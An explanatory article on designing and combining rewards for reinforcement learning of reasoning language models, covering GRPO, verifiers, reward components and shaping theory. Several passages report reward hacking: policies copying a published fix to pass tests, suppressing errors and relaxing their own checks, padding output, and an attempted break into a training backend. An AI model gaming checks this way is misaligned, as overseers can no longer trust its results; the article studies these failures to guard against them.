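# Reward design for reasoning language models: what is known about choosing and combining rewards in reinforcement learning

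## How a reward trains a language model to reason

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over all possible next tokens. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, and usually then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers to a set of questions. A program or another model gives each answer a score, called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This method does not require worked solutions for the model to copy, but someone must decide what earns the reward, and researchers disagree about how much to put into that decision.

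The method is now standard for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought (their working, in ordinary text) before they answer. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, the first models trained successfully with it were OpenAI's o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025. Its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe that Lambert helped to write. The name covers any training in which a program or model automatically checks each response and the result is used as the reward. *Tulu 3* gives 10 points for a verifiably correct response and 0 for anything else.

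Earlier chatbots learned mainly from human feedback, scored by a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Lambert contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost, where a judge has to weigh the answer's clarity and completeness, with the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", where a script compares the answer with 77.

### One training step

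The model being trained is called the policy, and it can be treated here as a distribution over responses to a question. Given the primes question, the policy samples a group of responses, with enough randomness that they differ. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the model of that name, reports sampling 16 responses to each of 32 questions per training step, or 512 in all. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on two large models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, reports 16 responses to each of 1,568 questions, or about 25,000 responses and up to 3.7 billion tokens per step.

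Next a verifier decides whether each response is correct. In mathematics, the policy puts its final answer in a box, a typesetting convention, and a short script extracts the answer and compares it with the reference. For code, the verifier runs unit tests. In Lambert's example, the policy has to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and one test checks that the tenth is 55. A verifier can also be a language model that compares the response with a reference. Training uses only the number the verifier outputs, so nearly any program can be a verifier. *Decomposer* (2026), a project that turns symbolic music into programs, executes each program the policy writes and scores the output. Verifiers do make mistakes. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2 (Gupta and Joshi, *Checking the Checkers*, 2026).

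A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy question nearly every response earns it, while on a hard one it may mark a rare success. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), therefore scores each response against the others for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $A_i$ is the advantage, the number of standard deviations by which the reward is above or below the group's mean. The older algorithm, PPO, compares rewards with the predictions of a second network, which is trained to predict the reward and is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory the second network would need.

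Suppose the policy writes eight responses to the primes question and two of them reach 77. The mean reward is 0.25. Each correct response is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so each of the two correct responses is pushed up more than each of the six wrong ones is pushed down. The variance here is divided by the group size, as in the formula in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026); dividing by 7 would give advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

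The rarer an outcome is among the responses, the larger its advantage is in magnitude. If only one response in eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65. If seven had been right, each would have had an advantage of +0.38, and the one failure −2.65. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *VERPO* (2026), skip the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example would then be +0.75 and −0.25, and a rare success would count for less.

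The formula also discards the scale of the reward. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one instead of 1 and 0. With these rewards, the advantages in the example are still +1.73 and −0.58. There is therefore nothing to tune with a single right-or-wrong reward, and weights matter only once a second component is added.

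During the update, every token in a response receives that response's advantage, and the optimiser raises or lowers the token's probability in proportion to it. The update therefore does not separate good steps from bad ones. If a response first counts 1 as a prime, then fixes the mistake and reaches the correct answer, 77, the update reinforces both the mistake and the correction.

Two devices keep any one update from going too far. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20%, from its value at sampling time, clipping removes the gain from pushing it further. In *DAPO*'s example, raising a token's probability from 0.01 brings no further gain above 0.012. The KL penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ), grows as the policy drifts from a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning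 began.

Over time, developers have relaxed the penalty for moving away from the reference copy. Its coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, which also replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DAPO* drops the penalty, on the grounds that a policy learning long chains of thought has to move far from where it started.

### Groups that teach nothing

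If all eight responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy receives no correction. The advantages are also zero if all eight are right. In both cases the question contributes nothing to the update, "however many of those rollouts were wrong", as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts it (a rollout is one sampled response).

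As training goes on, the policy answers more of the questions correctly every time, so the useful part of each batch shrinks. *DAPO* discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The paper adds its techniques to plain GRPO one at a time and measures accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students. This filter was added last and brought the largest single gain, from 42% to 50%, though the order of the additions can affect how much each one appears to contribute. *MiMo-V2.6* uses the same filter.

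Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt at a question succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1 - (1 - p)^k$. When the policy's pass@1 on a question is 1%, its pass@16 is about 15%, so roughly 85% of groups of 16 responses contain no success, and an accuracy reward provides no learning signal in those groups. At a pass@1 of 10%, about 80% of groups contain at least one success.

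DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The base model already had an average pass@1 of 15.6% on AIME 2024, and training raised this to 77.9%. Evaluators estimate pass@1 by averaging over many attempts at each question, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 64 for its AIME tests.

### What goes into a reward

The discussion so far has assumed an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer or result. A process reward also scores intermediate reasoning steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes an outcome reward as zero at every token except the last, and a process reward as given at the end of each step.

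*DeepSeekMath* tried both outcome and process rewards with GRPO. In the process version, a trained model scores every step, the scores are normalised across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. If a response has three steps with normalised scores of −1, +0.5 and +0.5, the tokens in those steps get advantages of 0, +1 and +0.5 respectively. The faulty first step is therefore not reinforced, whereas an outcome reward that favoured the response would have reinforced all three steps equally.

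Most rewards in use have several components. *ReasonXL* (2026), a project on reasoning in particular languages, adds up four, weighted 1.0 for accuracy, 0.3 for repetition, 0.2 for language and 0.1 for format. The table gives one working example of each common component.

| Component | What it scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The final answer | +1 if equivalent to the reference, −1 if not (*DAPO*) |
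| Format | Whether a program can find the parts of the response | A reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags (*DeepSeek-R1*) |
| Length | Tokens used | 0 up to 16,384 tokens, then a straight line down to −1 at 20,480 (*DAPO*) |
| Repetition | Loops and padding | A penalty between −1 and 0 for looping phrases, overused tokens and runs of one character (*ReasonXL*) |
| Language consistency | Mixing of languages in the chain of thought | Words in the target language ÷ all words (*DeepSeek-R1*) |
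| Step quality | Each reasoning step | One score per step from a trained model (*DeepSeekMath*) |
| Rubric scores | Qualities that a test cannot detect | Test result (0 or 1) × solution score × behaviour score (*MiMo-V2.6*) |

The reward in the rubric row multiplies its components, while the other rows add theirs, so a program that fails its tests earns zero regardless of its rubric score. This is called gating, which means rewarding one component only if another, here correctness, has been earned. The rubric also prevents silent groups when all 16 programs pass, because their rubric scores still differ and the update can use those differences.

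*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward with 34 components, grouped into sixteen weighted panels, for a model that transcribes documents. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses only one binary reward. Wrong answers and unreadable ones both receive 0, which enforces the format without a separate term.

Some reward components specify what the designer wants, such as a correct answer or a chain of thought in one language. DeepSeek added a reward for using one language because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The reward was meant to make the output easier to read, and people found that it did, so DeepSeek kept it even though a test on a smaller model showed slightly worse coding scores.

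Other components make the goal learnable. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for the required layout. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong and four have the layout. An accuracy reward alone would provide no learning signal. With the layout reward, those four get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, so the policy learns to put its answers where the verifier can find them. Partial credit on code works similarly, giving a program a fraction of the reward for passing some of its tests.

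A third group of components is meant to prevent side effects, many of which come from the other components. For example, the layout reward just described also requires at least 100 characters of reasoning, because otherwise a policy could earn it by writing almost nothing before the answer.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that does all three jobs for a single calculus problem whose answer is 117. A response that gives 117 scores 1.0. One that gives 118, a known near miss in which the calculus is right but one overlap goes uncounted, scores 0.6, and other wrong answers are scored on their steps. This partial credit allows a policy to improve before it first solves the problem, but the policy can also collect credit by repeating early steps. The reward therefore deducts 0.3 from responses that repeat themselves without reaching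 117, so a repetitive response that gives 118 scores 0.3. It also deducts 0.5 from responses that never box an answer, and the minimum score is zero.

Collecting credit for repeated steps is a case of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. Policies can also hack a plain outcome reward. *MiMo-V2.6* lists responses to software-repair tasks in which the policy passed the tests by installing a newer release of the package it was supposed to fix and copying the repair from there. Xiaomi's engineers blocked such exploits before training where they could find them, and set the reward to zero for confirmed cases, which stayed below 2% of responses throughout the final runs. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, reports a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so the run would have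 looked successful to anyone monitoring only the reward.

### Three views of where to put the effort

One view is that the reward should check only the answer, not the reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey, describes this approach as a bet that a strong model can find good reasoning from feedback on end results.

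Others hold that the reward should specify the desired behaviour, including sound steps, suitable length and readable reasoning, because a correct result can come from bad work. Pan and colleagues treat reward design as central to what a model learns. Xiaomi's audits found that policies rewarded only for test results increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors and relaxed its own checks.

The third view is that the result depends primarily on the starting model, because an update can only make more probable what the policy already sometimes produces. Lambert notes that this kind of training seems to have become viable only with leading models from about 2024 on. In *Tulu 3*, a stronger starting model usually did better on test questions, even though a weaker one could reach the same reward in training.

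## The case for rewarding only the correct answer

Advocates of rewarding only the correct answer make two arguments. First, when a program scores an answer by comparing it with a reference, the policy has few ways to earn reward without being right, and extra reward components mostly add new ones. Second, habits such as checking a step or breaking a problem into parts raise accuracy, so a policy trained on accuracy alone will come to use them more, without a designer having to name them.

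DeepSeek relied on the first claim when it trained R1-Zero without a neural reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that policies may exploit such a model during large-scale training, and that retraining it takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. *What Broke & Why* calls a rule-based reward "hard to game when the proxy equals the goal". Checking the numerical answer to a maths problem comes close to meeting that condition. Software tests are further from it, as Xiaomi found when a policy passed them by copying a published fix.

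The second claim follows from how the update works. Suppose a policy checks its work in 10% of its responses to a question, and succeeds 50% of the time when it checks and 30% when it does not. Its overall success rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32, and the standard deviation of the reward is √(0.32 × 0.68) = 0.466. In a large group, responses with a check have an average advantage of (0.5 − 0.32) / 0.466 = +0.39, and the others average −0.04. Training therefore makes checking more common, even though the reward has no term for it.

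Rewarding only the correct answer cannot reinforce checking if no sampled response contains a check. If a habit has no effect on accuracy, its average advantage is zero, so the update does not consistently make it more or less common. Padding and unreadable notation can therefore persist.

Supporters add that designers may not know which reasoning habits to encourage. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, solutions written by people often leave out reflection and verification.

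### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The main evidence is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek rewarded only for accuracy and format. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer. DeepSeek left out any request for reflection or a particular strategy because it wanted to see what training alone would produce.

In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. (The 77.9% quoted earlier comes from a later version.) Taking the most common answer among many attempts raised the 71.0% to 86.7%. During training, responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the policy began to revisit earlier steps and try alternative approaches. Partway through training, while solving an equation with nested square roots, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started the derivation again. DeepSeek took this as evidence that the right incentives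 are enough for a model to develop advanced strategies. The later version of the paper concludes that the key is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation.

DeepSeek's follow-up model, R1, scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero in competition maths but much higher in following instructions and programming. R1 added fine-tuning on readable examples, a language reward and, for general tasks, rewards from learned models. Its AIME score was 79.8%, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, though an intermediate version made with a small set of readable examples had dropped to 59.0%. The score on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, rose from 46.6% for R1-Zero to 83.3% for R1, and the rating on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, rose from 1,444 to 2,029. The extra stages changed both the data and the rewards, so the comparison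 doesn't separate their effects. It does suggest that the case for rewarding only accuracy is much stronger for competition maths than for a product people have to use. DeepSeek limits the approach to tasks with a dependable check, and gives writing as an example of a task without one.

### Were the habits there already?

Researchers accept the numbers for R1-Zero but disagree about the origin of its behaviour. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, on 500 competition problems. The base model already produced phrases such as "Aha" and "wait", and proposed verifying the problem. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same problems, but reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

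The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* offers a plausible source. The web pages in the base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, along with much mathematics and code. DeepSeek says it did not add synthetic data on purpose, but acknowledges that the base model had seen a significant amount of reasoning text.

In other training runs, reflection and checking seem to have strengthened gradually rather than appeared suddenly. *SRPO* (2025) found little checking early in training and clear reflection and backtracking later. In *Logic-RL* (2025), words such as "check" and "verify" slowly became more common over 1,800 steps, with no jump that would mark an "aha moment". The policy already showed some reflection and verification by step 10, which is so early that the starting model probably supplied these habits.

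The most detailed evidence concerns the word "wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 reinforcement learning runs that began from base models that hardly ever write it. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, while in 17 of the 18 runs the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% (the base scored low partly because of its prompt template) and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other reflective openings, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not replace it. But 13 of 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces started using the word.

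This counts against the idea that an accuracy reward reliably creates visible self-correction. It is weaker evidence about reasoning itself because, as Kou and colleagues point out, a model can recheck a step without writing that it is doing so.

Their results on models that already use the word are more favourable to the simple reward. The base version of OLMo-3, an openly documented model, wrote "wait" 4.9 times per 1,000 tokens, and reinforcement learning raised the rate to 12.4. The researchers then gave the model partial solutions, some with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of the flawed passages and 19.9% of the sound ones; afterwards, it followed 73.7% and 25.4%. The word became both more common and a better sign of an actual error, roughly as one would expect if training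 strengthens habits that help.

In another experiment, however, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", then trained it with an outcome reward. After 400 steps, the word did not appear in more than three million tokens of output, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. A phrase that looks like careful reasoning may contribute nothing to accuracy, in which case an accuracy reward does nothing to preserve it.

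The original GRPO formula may also explain at least some of the growth in R1-Zero's responses, which observers took for a habit of thinking longer. The formula divides each response's update by the response's length, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token than short ones. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token's share is −0.0029 in a 200-token response but −0.00029 in a 2,000-token one. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and found that wrong responses stopped getting steadily longer while reasoning performance held up.

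### A trillion parameters

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the boldest recent case for rewarding only the correct answer. They applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with one trillion parameters, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 1 for the required layout. The model reached 84.2% on AIME 2026 after the first stage of reinforcement learning and 92.5% after the second. Its responses contained numbered steps, checks of intermediate results and parallel approaches to the problem. They also contained remarks such as "brain fart", which the researchers trace to internet forums in the training data.

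The team had to add a hand-designed reward to get structured steps and self-verification from a smaller related model of 104 billion parameters, but both appeared in the larger model without one. Tang and colleagues call this a case of the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computation tend to overtake hand-built knowledge. If they are right, explicit rewards for behaviour compensate for weaknesses in the model, and will be needed less as models improve.

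However, two sizes from one model family are weak evidence of a trend. The evidence for the behaviours is mostly a set of example responses. The prompt also told the model to "reason step by step", so the numbered steps were to some extent requested, even though they weren't rewarded.

The recipe also needed more manual adjustment than its reward suggests. In tests on the smaller model, the first version of the format reward required only the reasoning tags. The policy exploited this by adding endless garbled text after its answer, so the team had to require each response to close its answer tags and then stop. Responses also kept getting longer, even on questions the model already answered perfectly. To fix this, the team collected the shortest correct responses, had the model cut redundant passages from them, and fine-tuned the base model on the result. It also changed how the update weights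 long responses. These changes introduced a preference for concise reasoning through the data and the loss formula rather than the reward. Tang and colleagues describe hand-crafted heuristics as redundant at this scale, which seems too strong given how much the recipe depended on them.

### JustRL

Developers had trained small reasoning models with elaborate recipes that involved several stages, changes of settings along the way and penalties for length. He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, left out nearly all of this. They took two 1.5-billion-parameter models that had already learned to reason by imitating larger ones, and trained each with plain GRPO, a binary reward and a simple rule-based checker. They used the same fixed settings for both models. Each question got eight responses, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens for the question and response together. The only refinement was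 a looser upper clipping limit, which let unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

The table shows average accuracy over nine mathematics benchmarks. The competing recipe in each row is more elaborate and starts from the same model.

| Starting model | Before | *JustRL* | Rival recipe | Tokens used, compared with rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.7% | 54.9% | 53.1% (ProRL-V2) | About half |
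| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 56.7% | 64.3% | 63.8% (QuestA) | Under half |

The margins are small, but the simple recipe also used less compute. Training ran for thousands of steps without the collapses that other groups cite as the reason for the techniques they add. On the first model, average response length fell from roughly 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 with no length penalty. The token limit may have helped, since a response that is cut off before it gives an answer presumably counts as wrong.

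This result mostly concerns the training procedure rather than the reward. Of the nine techniques the paper compares across recipes, only length control has much to do with what earns reward. Two ablations (runs that change part of a recipe to see its effect) are more relevant. Both used the first model and lasted more than 3,000 steps. The base recipe reached about 55% on AIME 2024. Adding *DAPO*'s penalty for overlong responses, which applied to the last 4,000 tokens before the limit, lowered the plateau to 50%. Keeping that penalty and switching to a more lenient verifier, which accepts more correct answers in unusual forms, lowered it to 45%.

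He and colleagues attribute the first drop to a loss of exploration. With the penalty, the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its token choices are, fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 in the base recipe. They think the policy settled on short responses before finding what worked.

The second drop is more surprising, because a verifier that makes fewer mistakes should help. They suggest two possible explanations. The first is that a strict checker gives fewer perfect scores, so its rewards may carry more information. With a binary reward, that could mean fewer groups in which every response passes and the policy learns nothing. The second is that requiring exact formatting may push the policy towards more precise work. If the second explanation is right, part of the "simple" reward's success came from an unstated format requirement, which fits poorly with the view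 that only correctness should count.

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a difference of five percentage points in these ablations is one and a half problems. He and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces the noise from sampling, but they report no repeat runs with different random seeds. They also did not test the lenient verifier without the penalty, so the experiment does not show what the verifier does alone. They note that the same penalty had worked in *DAPO*'s setting. They recommend that developers test extra techniques against a simple baseline first, but do not claim that such techniques never help.

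### A student's test of "less is more"

*Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, a 2025 bachelor's thesis by Pradipta at the University of Groningen, makes the claim most plainly. It compared three rewards on Qwen2.5-1.5B and concluded that simpler rewards lead to better performance. Pradipta trained the model on 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and tested it on about 1,300 more. The training was run five times with each reward, a precaution that many larger projects skip.

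The rewards, with $a$ for accuracy, $f$ for format, $c$ for length, $u$ for the share of three-word sequences that are unique, and $s$ for step markers such as "First" or "Step 1", were:

$$R_{\text{default}} = 0.8a + 0.2f$$

$$R_{\text{cosine}} = 0.8a + 0.05f + 0.1c + 0.05u$$

$$R_{\text{complete}} = 0.7a + 0.05f + 0.1c + 0.05u + 0.1s$$

All three rewards were gated, so a response in the wrong format scored zero. Accuracy was 48.4% with the default reward, 22.8% with the cosine reward and 29.9% with the complete reward. Three of the five cosine runs collapsed. Step markers appeared in 64.9% of responses under the default reward, which did not reward them, and Pradipta infers that the policy learned to use them by trial and error because they help.

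That inference lacks a baseline, because the thesis does not report how often the untrained model used step markers. The prompt had asked the model to reason before answering, so the markers may have been there from the start. It is also unclear whether they helped much. Under the default reward, responses with markers were right roughly 48% to 52% of the time, against 48.4% overall, which puts responses without markers between 42% and 49%. The thesis gives the same range for responses with markers under the complete reward. That is hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy of 29.9% there, since nearly every response had markers. Checking, the habit R1-Zero is known for, appeared in fewer than 1.2% of responses under every reward.

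The accuracy gap is large enough to take seriously, but the set-up could have widened it. Groups had only six responses, and the learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the rate in *JustRL*. Large updates may do more harm when the reward is noisy. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that such results carry over to other models. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, they trained three small models on GSM8K with groups of 4 and of 16. The larger groups helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the two bigger models often did as well or better with the smaller groups.

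Pradipta also changed the weights when adding components, which is another confound. Format has a weight of 0.2 in the default reward and 0.05 in the others, and the weight of accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.7 in the complete reward.

The biggest problem is the length term. With $p$ as the response's length divided by 500 tokens, capped at 1, it is

$$c = \begin{cases} 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \cos \pi p) & \text{if correct} \\ -0.1 - \tfrac{2}{5}(1 + \cos \pi p) & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

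As a response gets longer, up to the cap, $c$ rises from 0.8 towards 1.8 if the answer is correct and from −0.9 to −0.1 if it is wrong. The next table gives the total reward for a few responses, assuming no repeated phrases and, in the last column, at least three step markers.

| Response | Default | Cosine | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Correct, 500 tokens | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
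| Wrong, 100 tokens | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cosine reward still gives far more for correctness than for length. But when all six responses are wrong, the default reward scores well-formatted ones equally, while the cosine reward scores the longest highest. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn that small difference into a full-sized update. This fits Pradipta's account of the collapsed runs, in which the policy earned the length reward with wordy responses that had little content. Responses averaged 287 tokens under the default reward and 412 under the cosine reward.

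Both of the losing rewards contain this term. No run added only the step markers or only the repetition term, so the thesis does not show the effect of either alone. The complete reward, with five components, also did better on average than the cosine reward, with four, whereas a general rule against complexity would predict the opposite. The experiment supports only the conclusion that two particular mixtures, both of which rewarded length, failed on one small model. This is much narrower than Pradipta's suggestion that complex rewards hinder learning whatever the size of the model.

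Some people who favour automatic checks still would not use a bare right-or-wrong score. *What Broke & Why* recommends verifiable rewards wherever a task allows them, but attributes the most frequently repeated failure in its training runs to binary ones. When a policy almost never succeeds and so gets no useful signal, the book recommends giving partial credit through a continuous score.

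## The case for rewarding desired behaviour explicitly

Partial credit is meant for cases where correct answers are too rare for a policy to learn from right-or-wrong rewards. If a policy answers a question correctly 5% of the time and GRPO samples eight responses, the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.95⁸, or 66%. At a success rate of 1%, it is 0.99⁸, or 92%. In both cases, most groups provide no learning signal.

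Supporters of explicit rewards also argue that an answer check does not measure cost, language, readability or honesty, so a designer who cares about these has to include them in the reward. This argument would hold even if correct answers were plentiful.

### When correct answers are rare

Sampling more responses helps only slowly. The table gives the chance that a group contains no correct response, if attempts are independent.

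| Success rate per attempt | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

At a success rate of 1%, a developer would need 230 responses per question for a 90% chance of at least one success.

Partial credit helps because it can give wrong responses different scores. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, measured the benefit of denser rewards in robotics. They trained a classifier to tell actions in successful episodes from actions in failed ones, and added its output to the reward. In one set of experiments fine-tuning converged roughly twice as fast, and the method learned some tasks on which the outcome reward alone failed. But the classifier needs successes to learn from, so it cannot help a policy that never succeeds.

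Partial progress does not always lead to full success, either. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), on an NVIDIA model, describes training on tasks that require several tool calls. The official score on a public benchmark rose from 48 to 56. Further training kept improving coverage, which is how much of each task the model completes, but not the official score, which counts only tasks above a threshold.

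Developers can also keep the reward unchanged and choose questions that the policy sometimes gets right. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, ran a model eight times on each of more than 230,000 questions and dropped those it always or never answered correctly, which left 125,798. The argument from rarity is therefore strongest when the hard questions are the ones that matter and have no easier versions.

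### What an answer check leaves out

An accuracy reward gives a correct response the same score whether it uses 500 tokens or 5,000. *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026) trained a model to search a collection of images. When only correct answers were rewarded, training made the searches longer, and the model ran out of its budget more often. The researchers then deducted λ from the reward for each action. With λ = 0.02, searches became shorter and accuracy stayed about the same. With λ = 0.05, accuracy fell. If a correct answer is worth 1, a ten-action search loses a fifth of that value at λ = 0.02 and half of it at λ = 0.05.

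A right-or-wrong reward also encourages guessing. Suppose a correct answer receives 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" receive 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right receives 0.1 on average, so the policy does better by guessing. If a wrong answer instead receives -0.5, guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above one in three. The designer has to choose this penalty, because the answer key doesn't determine it.

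A model that acts through tools can finish a task but cause damage along the way that the result doesn't show. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a reward based on the share of required criteria that the model meets. If the model causes an unrequested side effect, the reward becomes 0.25*c* − 0.25. If *c* is the share of criteria met, a perfect result with such a side effect earns 0. An attempt to break into the backend of the training environment earns −0.25.

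Zeng and colleagues used a reward model to score responses from −5 to 5 on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. The visible answers kept getting longer, but the reasoning before them did not. The team added one penalty for answers much longer than the reasoning and another for long answers in general. Under their formula, a 3,000-token answer loses 3.5 points if it follows 500 tokens of reasoning and 1.5 points if it follows 2,600. The formula only counts tokens, so a policy could gain those two points by padding its reasoning. For questions with an answer key, the team rewarded only accuracy and format.

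### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers had studied the risks of extra rewards long before language models. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle, and rewarded it for driving towards a goal without penalizing it for driving away. It learned to circle the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a simple example of the same problem. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move forward also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the rider can collect reward forever by going back and forth without reaching the goal.

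Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which may be a rough guess at how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an additional

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards and equals 1 when there is no discounting. In Klassen's example, a step forward now earns 3 and a step back loses 3, so circling gains nothing. For a language model, the state is the question plus the text written so far.

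The proof idea is that the bonuses cancel. Over three steps, from the question $s_0$ to the finished response $s_3$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the finished response has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which depends on the question alone. The next table shows two responses to one question, with $\gamma = 1$ and guesses at the chance of success as potentials.

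| | $\Phi(s_0)$ | $\Phi(s_1)$ | $\Phi(s_2)$ | $\Phi(s_3)$ | Bonus at each step | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, correct | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.3, +0.4, −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Response B, wrong | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1, +0.2, −0.3 | −0.2 |

With an accuracy reward of 1 or 0, A ends with 0.8 and B with −0.2, so the gap is still 1. The bonus leaves the gap between any two policies unchanged, so the policy that was best without it is still best with it, even if the potentials are bad guesses.

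An ordinary bonus for step markers does not cancel out. At 0.1 per marker, a wrong answer with ten markers earns as much as a correct answer with none. Capping the bonus reduces this problem but does not remove it. If writing markers earns a policy the maximum bonus of 0.1 but lowers its accuracy from 60% to 55%, its average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.65, so training favours the less accurate policy. A designer could make the bonus potential-based by setting the potential to 0.1 times the number of markers so far, but the potential must return to zero at the end, so the last step would cancel everything the markers had earned. A bonus per token fails in the same way.

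*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction for rewards that language models write for other learners. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which route is best. A bonus at every step is worse, because it can favour longer routes or delaying the end of the episode.

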